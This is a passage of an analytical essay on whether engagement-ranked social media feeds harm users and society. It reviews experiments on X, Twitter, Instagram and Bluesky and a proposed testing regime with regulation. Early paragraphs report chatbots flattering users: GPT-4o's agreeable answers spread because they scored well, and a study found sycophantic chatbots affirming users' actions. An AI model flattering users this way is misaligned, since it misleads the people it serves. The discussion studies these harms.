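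The critic who replied to Vendrov and Nixon had a more basic objection to the comparison. The critic argued that alignment is about AI systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which recommender systems don't do. One of the two essayists answered that a small but growing share of recommenders learn by trial and error from rewards and can carry out new sequences of actions toward an objective. The essayist added that these systems constantly meet new situations because the world around them changes. The critic doubted this, because most systems trained that way seemed to repeat what had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest projects, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

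The critic is right that a better video queue would tell researchers little about how to control an AI system that makes plans to avoid correction. But the worked example doesn't require a plan, because sorting a list by a bad score is enough to put the wrong items at the top. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update doesn't involve deliberate scheming either, since agreeable answers could become more common because they scored well. The parallel between feeds and AI systems is sound for badly chosen rewards, which are one part of the alignment problem.

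### Compared with what?

Whether flattery harms people is a separate question from how it arises. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) discusses a study in *Science*, which found that chatbots from mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did on average. In several experiments, participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to think they were right and less likely to think they should apologize. The researchers concluded that sycophancy is prevalent and harmful.

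Tappin accepts that the study measures the effect of more sycophancy compared with less, but doubts that it shows how chatbots affect people overall. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The humans in the 49 percent comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit or advice columnists. Without a chatbot, many people would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them just as much. Tappin also describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3, a much older model, reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it.

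The same question applies to feeds. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon that people would certainly prefer its suggestions to random ones, so it was already aligned in this basic sense. Random suggestions are an easy standard to beat, but any other standard also needs to be justified. The potato-chip model subtracts from each item the value of what the user could have been doing instead. If the user has little else to do and that value is half a point per item, the 19-item session that was barely worthwhile before leaves the user 10.5 points ahead.

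Lubin and Gilbert's preferred trials compare people using a new version of a product with people kept on the old one. This design avoids guessing what users would do without the product, and it would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had measured flattery. However, such a trial shows only whether the new version is worse than the old one, so a product that was harmful from the start could keep passing as long as it didn't get worse.

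## Evidence from social media feeds and the limit Lubin proposes

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and one that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Researchers could therefore compare the two without the company's help. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on Lubin's claim, though they test a whole ranking system, not the engagement metric alone.

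### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 active X users in the United States. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

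Among people who turned on the algorithmic feed, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and political opinions moved to the right by 0.12. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance, hostility toward the other party and satisfaction with life did not change significantly.

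People who turned the algorithm off did not move back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organizations (11 percent of posts, compared with 27 percent). People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. This could also explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

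Lubin discussed these results with Philine Widmer, who co-wrote the paper, in the March 2026 podcast by DiResta and colleagues that treated algorithms and trusted voices as separate layers of influence. On X, these layers seem to have interacted, since the algorithm changed which voices people chose to follow.

The experiment supports part of Lubin's case. A ranking system that raised engagement also shifted opinions across a group of users, and a moderator checking single posts could not have detected the shift. But the experiment doesn't show that the engagement metric caused it. The algorithmic feed also added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that its effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. As in the creators experiment, the move to the right is also not a harm in itself. The researchers found no effect on well-being, but the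 participants were about 50 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about teenagers, the group Lubin worries about most.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

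The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Participants still liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

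Engagement therefore looks like a weak but useful proxy for what people want from Twitter in general, but a misleading one for what they want from political tweets. This supports Lubin's argument better than a count of angry posts would, because some users might have wanted the anger.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by what participants said they wanted. The new list contained less anger and less partisanship, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might please its users but harm society if they stopped hearing from their opponents. However, the list came from a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the algorithm. With a larger pool, users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other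 side.

The audit measured reactions to single tweets. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility toward the other party after seven weeks, perhaps because the reactions fade or need longer to add up. In a study of 715 American users, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the values X's algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own stated values, especially for Democrats.

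### Instagram's objection

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says people are worse off without the algorithm. According to *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026), Mosseri told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Australia was then consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Meta, which owns Instagram, makes its money from advertising and would lose some if people spent less time on the app.

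The fall in engagement is not evidence of harm, because people who want to scroll less might welcome it. The fall in satisfaction is a more serious objection. Mosseri gave no figure for it in the remarks Constantin reports, but it fits the slight overall preference that Milli and colleagues found. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems, similarly told Tech Policy Press that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

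Mosseri could be right about chronological feeds, but he treats them as the only alternative to engagement-based feeds, and there are others. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in which researchers tested a feed that limited the influence of a small number of extreme users. People with this feed saw less toxic content, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with an engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months, so the result may not hold on other networks or over longer periods.

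Satisfaction also measures only the effect on users. People on X could have enjoyed the algorithmic feed while it changed their views about Ukraine, and satisfaction scores would not have shown the change.

### Keeping the target and adding a limit

In their 2023 white paper, Lubin and Gilbert propose a test that would work like a circuit breaker. Companies could go on maximizing engagement, or anything else, until the test showed that a product was damaging the health of a population. The remedy doesn't involve a chronological feed.

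Someone first has to choose a harm serious enough to justify restricting a company. Lubin and Gilbert suggest starting with mental health, particularly among teenagers, and trust between people, because few would object to protecting either. Ideally, a body of experts would then choose the measures. One candidate is the PHQ-2, a depression screen scored from 0 to 6 based on how often a person has felt down or taken little interest in things in the past two weeks. Higher scores are worse. Trust can be measured by asking people whether most people can be trusted. Another tool is the Photographic Affect Meter, in which users pick whichever of 25 pictures best matches their mood.

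The rules would also state in advance which groups to examine and how large a change would require action. The company would add the questions to trials it already runs. For a major new feature, it would compare the two groups in the A/B test. Smaller changes are harder to test one at a time, so it could compare users who received a whole quarter's changes with a holdout group that received none. No single change would have to pass on its own, so a company could offset a slightly harmful change with a beneficial one. The simplest version uses one holdout group for the entire product, though it would then be hard to tell which change caused a bad result.

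Outside reviewers with no financial stake, probably from universities or nonprofits, would analyze the results. The raw data would stay on the company's systems, and the public would get a summary. If a test of the whole product showed harm, the company would return to the last version tested. Reviewers would track whether this solved the problem, and the rules would provide for escalation if it didn't.

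Lubin and Gilbert offer the following duties as one option, so that small companies would not face the full cost of testing.

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Run enforceable tests of the whole product every quarter, with results for key subgroups |
| 100 million | Run enforceable tests of the whole product every month, and test specific launches in any part of it that has at least 50 million users, with results for key subgroups |

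In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its political effects, so the last step, going back to an old version, might not undo a harm either. It would mainly protect people who had not yet used the new version. That is a good reason to test a major change on a small group before releasing it to everybody.

### How many answers a test needs

Harms that matter across a population can be very small on average, and detecting them takes a lot of data. Suppose reviewers want to detect a difference of 0.05 points on the PHQ-2, which is what would result if one person in twenty scored a point higher. On a platform with 50 million users, that would be 2.5 million people. Assume that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that reviewers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. These two requirements contribute the values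 0.84 and 1.96 to the standard formula:

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 14,100

The test therefore needs about 28,200 answers in all. Reviewers would need the same number again for each subgroup they want to study separately, such as teenage girls. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many answers.

The assumed difference of about 0.03 standard deviations is realistic for the effect of a feed, since *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a change in polarization of about the same size.

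The largest platforms could collect this many answers overall, but they would get too few from some subgroups. Suppose a platform with 50 million users holds back 1 percent of them, and 2 percent of people answer the survey. The holdout group then supplies 10,000 answers. That is enough to test all users together if the company surveys far more people outside the group, since the test would then need only about 7,100 holdout answers. But if teenagers make up a tenth of users, they supply only 1,000 of the holdout answers, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 points or more. Lubin and Gilbert would survey extra people from groups at risk and use statistical models to fill gaps, but they accept that some groups will remain too small to measure.

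False alarms are a problem too. If reviewers check two harms in five subgroups every quarter, they make 40 comparisons a year. Even a harmless product would show an average of two statistically significant differences a year by chance, one of them suggesting harm. A company shouldn't have to withdraw a product because of one such result, so the rules would need a stricter standard or a repeat test. Either would require more answers or more time.

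### What the trials could miss

A PHQ-2 score is a proxy for mental health. A company could improve scores without making anyone healthier, for instance by showing cheerful posts just before the survey. Lubin and Gilbert's design gives companies less reason to do this, because engagement remains the target and they gain nothing from improving a score that already passes. But a company whose profitable product is about to fail would still be tempted. Lubin and Gilbert want several kinds of measure, including some that don't rely on surveys, which would make the test harder to game.

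People who leave a platform also stop answering its surveys. If a change drives away the unhappiest users, the average survey score will improve. Reviewers would have to follow everyone in the original groups, including people who quit, to avoid mistaking this for a benefit.

A harder problem is that users affect one another. If the ranking rewards angry posts, people will write more of them, and some will reach the holdout group. Both groups could then become less trusting while the difference between them stayed near zero. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about the earlier Facebook and Instagram experiment, which could not detect changes in what people choose to post. Their own audit has a similar limitation, because years of engagement ranking may already have shaped the tweets in the chronological feed.

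Comparing whole regions could catch more of these effects, and Lubin and Gilbert note that companies often launch features in a few places first. But a comparison of 30 cities is much less precise than one of 30,000 people, and posts travel between cities. Lubin and Gilbert's trials are therefore better suited to harms a feed does directly to individual users, such as lost sleep, than to a general decline in trust. This is a problem for the proposal because they treat the effects on society as the main reason for acting.

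### Could a law require the tests?

Companies have little reason to adopt the limit voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes part of the way toward compelling them by requiring platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess their risks every year, including risks to public health and elections, and to undergo independent audits. In *Tech Policy Press* in June 2023, Lubin and Gilbert argued that most harms of this kind will be very hard to identify unless regulators also specify the measures and trials to use. In *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) noted that official guidance lets auditors run tests, including experiments, but were unsure whether auditors would use this to run randomized trials.

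The First Amendment may prevent the United States from imposing such a limit. Courts might treat the ordering of posts as the platform's own speech, and Thorburn and colleagues think that forcing a company to reorder posts, even for a temporary experiment, could violate its rights. Lubin and Gilbert reply that their limit does not depend on what anyone says and applies only after a test shows harm. They admit that courts might not accept this argument. As a fallback, they suggest that a law could require only reports, hoping that public evidence of harm would push companies to act.

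Lubin's July 2023 *Lawfare* article, which the Berkman Klein Center quotes, makes a similarly modest proposal: access to the results of experiments that companies have already run. This would be easier to achieve than a limit, but if a company's trials measured only engagement, publishing the results would reveal little about depression or trust.

A Minnesota law along these lines took effect in July 2025. According to Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*, it requires social media companies to disclose their product experiments, among other things. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, has sued to block the disclosure rules. It argues that they compel speech and curb editorial discretion, according to MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*. Thorburn and colleagues think a company that must publish its experiments may avoid testing for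 harm at all, so they would give outsiders some power to start experiments.

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 report to which Lubin contributed, recommends new trials as well as disclosure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) explains that in these trials, platforms would keep a group of users on an unchanged product for at least 12 months, have the results independently audited and publish them. It opposes laws that mandate chronological feeds, which may expose people to more abuse and reward accounts that post constantly. It also calls on companies to disclose how they judge the teams that build recommender systems.

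*Better Feeds* recommends that companies design for "long-term user value", meaning what people want on reflection, whereas the white paper would keep engagement as the target and add a limit. The trials *Better Feeds* recommends everywhere would measure that value. It proposes measuring harm to groups at risk only in countries outside the United States, where the law may allow more. The American version could therefore miss a feed that users value but that damages society, which is the kind of problem the white paper's limit is meant to detect.

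A judge allowed a Minnesota case against TikTok to proceed, ruling that the First Amendment did not bar claims about how the app's features facilitate harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors while TikTok, Meta and Google challenge it (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Both are early rulings, and neither concerns compulsory experiments. No American or European law yet appears to require platforms to run randomized tests for harm or to withdraw a product that fails one.
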